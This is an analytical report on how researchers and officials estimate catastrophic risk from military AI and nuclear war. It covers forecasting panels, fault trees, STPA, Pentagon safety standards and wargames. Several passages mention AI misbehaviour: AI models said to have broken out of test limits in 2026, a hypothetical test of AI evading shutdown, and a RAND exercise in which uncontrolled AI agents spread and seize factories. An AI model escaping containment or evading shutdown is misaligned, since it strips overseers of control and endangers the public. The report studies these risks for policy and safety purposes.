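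Political forecasts are harder to check than technological ones. Open Philanthropy notes that most old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, and that the data needed to settle them may be secret or may no longer exist. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, used forecasts that were easier to score, which experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The team chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

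This is about the closest anyone has come to scoring experts' 25-year forecasts on a nuclear question, and it suggests that knowledge can help even that far ahead. But only a handful of states acquired nuclear weapons in that time, so the result depends on a few cases. The spread of nuclear weapons also leaves evidence, such as reactors, tests and treaties, that an accidental war would not.

### Forecasts of the catastrophes themselves

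The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to collect probability forecasts for several catastrophes at once. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. The participants first forecast alone and then debated in teams for months, but their forecasts hardly converged.

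The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its AI forecasts proved inaccurate. In 2025 the organisers checked the questions that had come due. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July of that year. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had excellent records in geopolitics but badly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The organisers found no link between accuracy on the short-range questions and views about long-range risk, so these results do not prove the more worried experts right about catastrophe.

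The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of this work, has since run more specialised panels. In 2024 it published estimates of nuclear risk from 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its AI panel answered questions about catastrophe. The panel gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

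| Panel | Event | By | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Nuclear panel, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| AI panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% | – |
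| AI panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% | – |

On questions that both groups answered, the experts were more worried than the superforecasters. The experts may know more, or people who fear nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters tend to rely on base rates, which worked well in the IARPA tournament but poorly on questions about AI. For the reasons given above, Brier scores cannot resolve the disagreement.

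None of these panels estimated the risk from military AI separately. The nuclear estimates cover every cause of nuclear war, and the AI estimates cover every way that AI could kill. The closest question, from the 2026 panel, concerns a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

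### The 2026 survey of officials

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, that drew attention because dozens of current and former US officials saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July, a response rate of about 32%. They found people through professional networks and then through respondents' suggestions, and offered each $150. Sixteen people answered in interviews and the rest online. Of the 111, 87% had worked for the US government and 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project.

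The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and 87% of those who answered put it at 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of that spread may come from respondents interpreting "operating outside human control" differently. In July and August 2026, several AI models broke out of the limits of their tests and acted on real systems. A respondent with that kind of event in mind could reasonably answer 75% without disagreeing with someone who answered 1% because they were thinking of a permanent takeover.

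Far fewer respondents (26%) gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. For nine of these 34, the estimate and the limit fell in the same band. A quarter of those who answered the question about acceptable risk said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

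Respondents also appear to have found the numerical questions hard. The survey asked for the years by which advanced AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Nineteen people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10% year later than their 50% year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues corrected two sets of answers that looked like simple reversals and discarded the 10% and 90% estimates from the other seventeen.

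They acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already care about AI risk, so the 33% cannot be taken as the Pentagon's view, let alone as a calibrated forecast. It does show that many people with government experience take loss of control seriously enough to assign it a high probability.

### Ways round the missing feedback

Forecasters who cannot wait until 2100 to learn whether they were right have tried several substitutes.

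A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the effect of rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the probability rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. The nuclear panel also used conditional questions to estimate how much particular policies, such as better crisis communications, would lower the risk. Such estimates are more useful to policymakers than a single total. But forecasters can be scored only on the condition that comes true, and a difference in risk between two conditions is not necessarily caused by the conditions themselves. A world with rapid AI progress might also have worse relations between great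 powers, which could raise the risk separately.

Short-term indicators let people check part of a long-term forecast early. Suppose an expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. She says it would be 5% if an independent tester finds by 2030 that AI systems can evade shutdown, and 1% if not. To be consistent, she must give that finding a 25% chance, which anyone can compare with the actual result in 2030. But most of her argument depends on the 5% and 1% estimates, which nobody can check.

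Tetlock and others studied 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptical group's was about 0.1%. After weeks of discussion, they agreed on questions that would resolve by 2030, but they expected the answer to even the best one to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

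Reciprocal scoring is a substitute for scoring forecasts against actual outcomes. The organisers divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each group for predicting the other's median answer. If the groups cannot communicate, the safest strategy is to work out what careful, well-informed people would conclude, which usually means looking for the truth. In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters working under this rule were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy. However, if both groups have read the same books and share the same mistake, the method rewards them for predicting it.

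### AI forecasters

Language models can now do much of this work. IARPA experimented with pairing people and statistical models in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition in the late 2010s, but the large gains came with newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have learned them in training. In October 2025 superforecasters led with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. The models had already passed the general public. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition.

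The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. The leading model in that comparison dated from February 2025 and is now several generations old. People have probably lost most or all of their lead over models on short-range questions.

A defence ministry could use such systems to update thousands of forecasts every day, including conditional forecasts that a human panel would find too tedious to make. On catastrophes, though, the models get as little feedback as people do, and much of their training data on the subject comes from the same experts. If several allied governments used the same model, their forecasts would also agree because they shared a source, not because independent analyses had reached the same conclusion.

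### Do the numbers inform or mislead?

Critics say that a probability for an unprecedented event is just an opinion expressed as a percentage. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum essay on an early tournament, compares long-range forecasts to opinion polls because the forecasts depend on too many conditions for anyone to track. Experimental evidence supports this concern. When researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction from AI as a percentage, the median answer was a few per cent. When they asked for odds and listed some rare events for comparison, the median fell below one in a million. Answers that vary this much with the way the question is presented do not measure the risk.

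Experts' estimates are more stable than that, but people can still trust them too much. An official who sees "5% by 2045" in a briefing may not ask how many people answered or whether anyone could ever check their accuracy. In its work on military AI, RAND's team advised against multiplying probability by impact unless analysts are confident of both. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed ways to quantify uncertainty about AI risk without probabilities.

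The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. The Federation of American Scientists argues that policymakers must make assumptions about where AI is going and can only choose whether to state them. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the annual chance of a nuclear war whose losses a ministry values at $10 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance without it exceeds 1 in 50,000 a year. A ministry that refuses is behaving as if the chance were lower, or as if the safeguard did not work.

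The reply is correct within its limits, but it also shows that a rough estimate is often enough to make a decision. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the nuclear panel's estimates come to about 0.24% a year for experts and 0.05% a year for superforecasters. Both are far above the 0.002% threshold, so the ministry could buy the safeguard without deciding which group is right.

But a safeguard against false reports from AI would reduce only the share of the risk that passes through AI. If that share were 1%, the experts' estimate would fall to 0.0024% a year and the superforecasters' to 0.0005%, which are on opposite sides of the line. The decision would then depend on the share, which none of these panels has estimated.

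## Probability models and system hazard analysis

One way to estimate AI's share of the risk of nuclear war is to break the path to war into steps, estimate how often each step would happen, and ask which steps AI would change. Most methods for doing this come from safety engineering.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident. The analyst puts the unwanted outcome at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins alternatives, and if they are all unlikely, adding their probabilities gives a good approximation. An event tree works forward from a trigger, such as a false alarm, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail.

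Suppose an early-warning centre gets 10 false alarms a year. Two checks each miss 1% of them, and leaders act on 10% of the alarms that both checks miss. These numbers are invented. If the checks are independent, the rate of mistaken launches is

10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years. Now suppose both checks rely on the same AI model. Whatever fooled the model the first time will often fool it again, so the second check misses half of what the first one missed:

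10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year

That is one in 200 years, fifty times the earlier rate, although each check tested alone would still miss only 1%.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. If just 1% of the first check's misses had a cause that always defeated the second check too, the rate at which both checks miss would nearly double. Better models also help less when the checks share causes of failure. Cutting each check's miss rate to 0.1% would lower the risk a hundredfold if the checks were independent, but only tenfold if the second still missed half of what the first missed. The shared cause could be the model itself, a satellite feed, a set of training data or a software update. A buyer may not know that two products from different companies run on the same model.

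### A model of war by false alarm

The best-known public fault tree for nuclear war is in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013). It covers the case in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. It excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

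The fault tree follows the American warning procedure. When one sensor system reports a possible missile, officers hold a conference to investigate. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the report, they hold a second conference to assess the threat. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a third and brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. A mistaken war therefore requires a false alarm, its promotion to the president, and a decision to launch. This can happen in calm periods or in a crisis, when a single unresolved sensor report might be enough. Another possible trigger is a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a missile strike.

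| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-level alarms | 43 to 255 a year | US figures, 1977–83 |
| Alarms that a second sensor system confirms | None or two a year | US figures, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch | A formula for events that have never happened | No launch so far |

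For each type of alarm, Barrett and colleagues multiplied the yearly rate by the probability of every later step, then added the results. They repeated this 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Their preprint gives these annual probabilities of a mistaken launch:

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
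| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both sides keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both sides lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000. The medians also seem high compared with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear panel, which were 0.24% a year or less for a major nuclear war from any cause. The historical record provides little evidence for choosing between these estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war would be strong evidence only against estimates above 8% a year.

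The formula for the launch decision is one reason the figures are high. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If leaders have faced *n* such warnings and never launched, the average estimate is then 1/(*n* + 2). Barrett and colleagues knew of one case, the Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar picked up in 1995. The formula therefore gives one in three, a figure that depends more on the starting assumption than on evidence about how presidents decide.

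The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. Moving the submarines gives leaders more time, and it lowered the median in both columns even when only one country did it. Terrorist attacks contributed far less risk than ordinary false alarms.

Barrett and colleagues did not include AI, but their equations show where it could help. They put the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out at

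*e*^(−*w*/*y*)

where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. With ten minutes available and an average of two, the chance is about 0.7%. If AI halved the average to one minute, it would fall to about 0.005%, roughly 150 times lower. That is a large benefit, but it depends on the shape of the curve, which Barrett and colleagues chose mainly on mathematical grounds. The equation also has no place for an AI that answers in seconds and is sometimes confidently wrong. That would need a new branch in the tree. And they treated most inputs as uncorrelated, which would no longer be reasonable if the same AI served several steps.

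### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Fault trees work well for parts that break, but less well for accidents in which every part does what its designers specified. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such accidents. The analyst treats safety as a control problem and looks for ways people and machines could give each other the wrong instructions. An analyst could, for example, apply STPA to an AI adviser that merges satellite and radar data in an early-warning centre and tells the duty officer how likely an attack is.

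The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, in this case a nuclear launch against a country that has not attacked and a failure to warn of a real attack. It then names the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that leaders believe an attack is under way when it is not.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who directs whom and what information comes back. Leaders direct the commander, the commander directs the duty officer, and the officer decides which alarms to report upwards. Sensor data reach the officer through the AI. The map should also include the contractor that updates the model, because an update can change what the officer sees.

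The team then takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts:

| The action is | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The officer does not report a real attack because the AI labelled it a sensor fault. |
| Given when it should not be | The officer reports an attack because the AI counted one satellite reading twice. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The officer reports an attack before radar could have confirmed it. |
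| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The commander keeps forces on alert after the officer has cleared the alarm. |

Finally, the team writes causal scenarios that explain why someone would act that way. In one scenario, the AI counted the same satellite reading twice, once straight from the satellite and once through an allied intelligence report. The screen showed "two sources, 94% confidence" without naming the sources, and the officer had ninety seconds to decide. The software met its specification and the officer followed procedure. From this scenario, the team can require that the system trace each report to its original sensor, that the officer be able to see the raw radar track, and that nobody install an update during a crisis.

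System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not produce probabilities, so the team does not need to invent any, but it may end up with two hundred unsafe actions and no way to tell which ten are worth paying to prevent. The results also depend on what the team includes in the analysis. It should include a rival's warning system, since each side reacts to the other's alerts, but the team will know very little about how that system works.

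### Risk pathways and frameworks for nuclear command

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It describes six AI risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intended, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, and whether it involves one agent or several. It then traces each risk from a hazard through an event to the harm. The paper sets the threshold for catastrophe at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

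The dimensions help an analyst choose a method. Chin recommends traditional risk management when causes follow one another in a line, and techniques like STPA when they interact and feed back on each other. A false warning that two rivals' systems amplify clearly involves this kind of feedback.

The path closest to military AI is disappointing because it does not specify what sets off the war, so officials cannot tell which step to interrupt. In this path, a race to develop AI raises tension between states, and the war that follows "could be triggered by any event". Chin acknowledges that each path is only one scenario and that he assigns no probabilities.

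Published frameworks for AI in nuclear command and control mostly rely on judgement too. In a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Jill Hruby and Nina Miller weighed the benefits of particular uses of AI against their risks. Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan argued in *War on the Rocks* in 2024 that promising to keep a human in the loop is not enough, and that governments should regulate by results, as they do with civil reactors.

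Numerical risk limits have a military precedent. Since 1968 the Pentagon has required that a nuclear weapon in an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. There seems to be no comparable public limit on the chance that warning software misleads a president. Barrett wrote in a 2016 paper for RAND that the United States did not appear to consistently use any method to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

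### The Pentagon's safety standard

The Department of Defense has a general method for judging whether its equipment is safe, set out mainly in *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers list a system's hazards, rate each one for severity and probability, and look up the combination in a table that gives a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Someone with the proper authority must then accept any remaining risk.

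The standard's top severity category, "Catastrophic", starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so a fatal workshop accident and a nuclear war get the same severity score. The lowest probability level for a hazard that has not been eliminated, "Improbable", generally means less than one in a million. A catastrophic but improbable hazard is rated Medium, so it does not need formal agreement from the users' representative, which is required only for Serious and High risks.

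The standard's risk table can give strange results. Suppose a system had a one-in-two-million chance of starting a war that killed 100 million people. The expected toll is 50 deaths, but with the standard's example probabilities the risk is rated Medium. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing one technician gets the higher rating of Serious. Programmes can get approval for a different table, and any programme whose system might affect nuclear forces ought to do so.

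The standard defines a mishap by unintentional harm, so it may not cover a mistaken war, because a leader who launches an attack on false information intends to kill people. The standard also makes analysis of how several systems interact an optional task, which a contract has to specify.

The Department of Defense has stricter standards for safeguards than those proposed in much of the debate about military AI. It says engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective features, then warning devices. Training and procedures, such as telling an officer to be sceptical of the AI, come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for hazards in the two worst severity categories.

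The standard treats software separately because software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware", as quoted by the testing company LDRA. According to NDIA, a defence industry association, engineers assess how much control the software has over a hazard and combine that with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index. The index determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

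The classification of an AI adviser could therefore determine whether anyone has to examine its detailed design and code. If engineers class it as merely influencing an officer's decision, the standard requires neither examination, even when the hazard is catastrophic. If they decide that the officer has no time to do anything but follow its advice, they could class it as semi-autonomous, and the standard would require both. Even then, reading the code would reveal little about a language model's behaviour, which comes from billions of learned numbers.

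Pentagon officials know the standard needs work. They amended it in September 2023, mainly to cover harm to civilians, according to Hales (2023) in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps and that the department might revise, replace or cancel the standard. Meanwhile, Mutuel (2024) described the Army aviation and missile safety office's work on its own approach to certifying AI software in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still using the 882E risk levels in its safety instructions.

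### Normal accidents and missing branches

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people analyse them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine unexpectedly, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another before anyone can step in. Perrow thought this made nuclear weapons so dangerous that countries should give them up.

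Chin gives the example of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values before prices rebounded, all within half an hour. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Two rival warning systems reacting to each other's alerts would have no equivalent of an exchange to pause them.

Other researchers answered Perrow by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have few serious accidents. They credited constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. But nobody gets the daily practice at nuclear crises that carrier crews get at their work. Perrow's theory cannot replace a risk model because it does not predict how often accidents will happen. It does suggest building in more time, and Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to reach much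 the same conclusion about submarines.

Perrow's argument does mean that some branches will be missing from any tree. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed counting the chance that the model itself is wrong. Take the invented early-warning centre with independent checks and its risk of 0.0001 a year. If there is a 5% chance that the analyst left out something important, and the risk in that case is 0.01, the overall figure is

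0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

The missing branches now account for more than four-fifths of the risk. The 5% is also a guess, but leaving it out assumes a value of zero.

Two analysts who agree on the branches can still assign them very different probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research will cause a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

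### Borrowed terms

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a different complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. Their main example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. A safety case depends on a prior decision about how much risk is acceptable, which they say society should make through democratic debate. They say AI companies write safety cases around claims like "the model will not cause a 'large-scale catastrophe'", without defining the term or giving a number.

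Industrial engineers do use numbers to rate safety functions. In the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a safety function at the lowest level fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level fails between 0.001% and 0.01%. The two independent checks in the invented example would together miss 0.01% of alarms, which is on the edge of the highest level. If they shared an AI, they would miss 0.5%, which is two levels lower. A general test of the model would not reveal this difference, which supports the argument that engineers must assess the model in a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the Pentagon for evaluating language models by their general capabilities instead.

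Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat loss of control as speculation that distracts from real safety work. An AI that acts against its operators' intent is a hazard under MIL-STD-882E's definition, and the 2026 incidents in which models escaped their test limits make loss of control harder to dismiss. Traditional engineering doesn't supply the missing number either. MIL-STD-882E prescribes a thorough process for software because software reliability could not be calculated the way hardware reliability is. But that is a reason to be more careful with such systems, and Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a safety case with no threshold proves very little.

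### Comparing the methods

If the inputs are so weak, why build these models at all? Beard and colleagues reviewed more than 60 estimates of the likelihood of existential hazards, a category in which they included human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. About 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model or data, and that included every source on AI. They then rated the methods informally:

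| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Average of expert opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation, including from near misses | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

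A Bayesian network extends a fault tree by giving the probability of each event for every combination of the events that influence it. The shared-AI calculation is a very small Bayesian network, because the second check's miss rate depends on whether the first failed. Analysts can also update a network as evidence arrives. But they must supply many more probabilities than a fault tree requires, and Beard and colleagues warn that analysts' starting assumptions can largely determine the result when data are scarce. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

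Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that analysts must account for severity as well as probability, and should design their work to help someone make a decision. A model can help with a decision even when its total is not believable. In the invented example, the fiftyfold increase depends only on how often the second check misses what the first one missed. The estimates for the number of alarms and for how leaders behave could both be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing that ratio.

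A defence ministry could measure in peacetime how often two checks miss the same alarms. US figures for 1977 to 1983 total 999 first-level alarms. If officials ran both checks on a file of that size, the first would miss about ten. A second check that shared its weaknesses would miss about five of those ten, while an independent one would probably miss none. However, the test would cover only the kinds of alarm in the file, and an adversary trying to deceive the model would look for others.

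## Wargames and exercises with human players

A fault tree for accidental nuclear war requires an estimate of how often leaders would act on a false warning, but there is almost no historical evidence to base one on. Wargames, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences, are a way to study that decision directly. Watching the players can reveal reasons for acting that an analyst would not have thought of, though it will not show how often real leaders would act.

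### The parts of a wargame

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a game from a player's perspective. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran the game in Washington in the autumn of 2025.

A designer starts with a question, in this case roughly whether people in a crisis would rely on an AI-enabled weapon and how they would cope if it went wrong. The designer then chooses roles to fit the question. Here, political staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders advising Xi Jinping. The designer also writes a scenario in which the players must make a choice. In this scenario, the United States had announced new missiles for Taiwan, both navies had gathered nearby, and a Chinese commander wanted to switch on an AI system that could run the defences of every ship in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in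 tests but had never been used in combat.

The players then make their moves. Keating's group allowed the system on condition that a person gave the order to fire. After each move, an adjudicator decides what happens as a result, using fixed rules, dice, a computer model or their own judgement. In this game, the script called for the system to malfunction and kill American personnel, which brought the two countries to the brink of war. The game normally ends with a debrief, where the players explain their choices. This is often the most useful part, since two teams can make the same move for opposite reasons.

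All the groups in the Hoover game kept a person in control of firing, however bad the crisis became, which is modest evidence that people are reluctant to delegate the decision to fire. The designers built the malfunction into the game, so its occurrence is not evidence of anything.

Designers use exploratory games when they do not yet know which factors matter. They give players plenty of freedom and may run the game only once. Analytic games are closer to experiments. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) defines them as games that control variables, are run many times and test specific hypotheses. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a scenario, often to find gaps in a plan, and there may be no opponent. People use these names loosely, and reporters use "wargame" for almost any such exercise.

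### A blockade by one ship

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study of how AI and autonomous weapons might affect deterrence and escalation in a conventional war. They drew partly on a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed such weapons in large numbers. Junichi Fukuda described the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo.

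China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack made little difference because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, while China only watched.

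On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this and did not know what it was meant to signal. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The Japanese and American forces sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the war. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets withdrew, China declared victory and the game ended, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

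Neither side had expected this. China may have thought that destroying uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody died, but each attack drew in forces that could kill people. The Chinese side let AI make many of its decisions while it still had crews in harm's way, which Wong and colleagues thought was the most dangerous combination. Japan and the United States kept people in charge and put machines at the front, which was safer but let China decide when the conflict would escalate. An official who wants to keep humans in control would need to solve that problem.

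RAND also reports that players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In Fukuda's account, misreading the other side caused more of the trouble than speed did. A single game cannot settle which mattered more. It also cannot show how a military AI would behave, because Laoshi was fictional and somebody presumably had to make up its advice. The game, which ended well short of nuclear use, does show how people react to an opponent's move that makes no sense to them.

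Breaking Defense (2024) reports that in another game, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution asked experts how uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated, because fewer accidents would still mean fewer chances for algorithms to escalate a clash.

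### Games about advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams play the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they race to build more powerful AI. Players explore where that race might lead, and military AI is only one part of it. By 2024 the game's facilitators had run 43 games over four years, and they published the patterns they had noticed. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a rival can steal a model instead of building one, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

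Forty-three sessions is a lot for this field, but these lessons rest on facilitators' observations, not on a comparison between groups that played under different conditions. The sessions also all rely on the designers' assumptions about how quickly AI can advance and how dangerous it can become, so if those assumptions are wrong, further sessions will repeat the error.

RAND's "Day After" exercises have a narrower aim, which is to identify what the US government would wish it had prepared if a crisis with advanced AI began within 12 to 18 months. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs held in 2025. The 50 players, 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security.

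In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to preempt any Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. They needed China's help at once to lock down networks if a rogue AI was responsible. Because they could not do both, a government that guessed wrong in the first week might threaten the country whose help it needed most, which is also a nuclear power. The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

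The players also found that they had few options. In every run they wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. All four groups wanted a back channel to China that had existed before the crisis. One group realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone else was planning to use to coordinate.

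These discoveries are useful even if the scenario is unlikely. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because its consequences could be so large, so the players' alarm is not evidence that it will happen. The runs were also not equally informative about officials, since one group consisted of a single government staffer and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. People who are asked what they lack in an emergency will name many things, and a few more runs would probably make the list longer. The list also doesn't include what each item would cost.

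*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise in the series, which had ten runs and 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, so the catastrophe does not begin with armed forces using AI.

### The US Army's exercises with industry

The Army's recent AI exercises aimed instead to get useful technology into service faster. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted the first in September 2025 with about 15 chief executives. That exercise led to Project ARIA, which covers AI for front-line units, budgeting and supply chains.

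The second exercise took half a day at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 and dealt with cyber defence. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike among the companies that sent senior executives. In the scenario, set during a Pacific crisis in 2027, an enemy's AI repeatedly attacked Army networks, adapting each time, too fast for human defenders to keep up.

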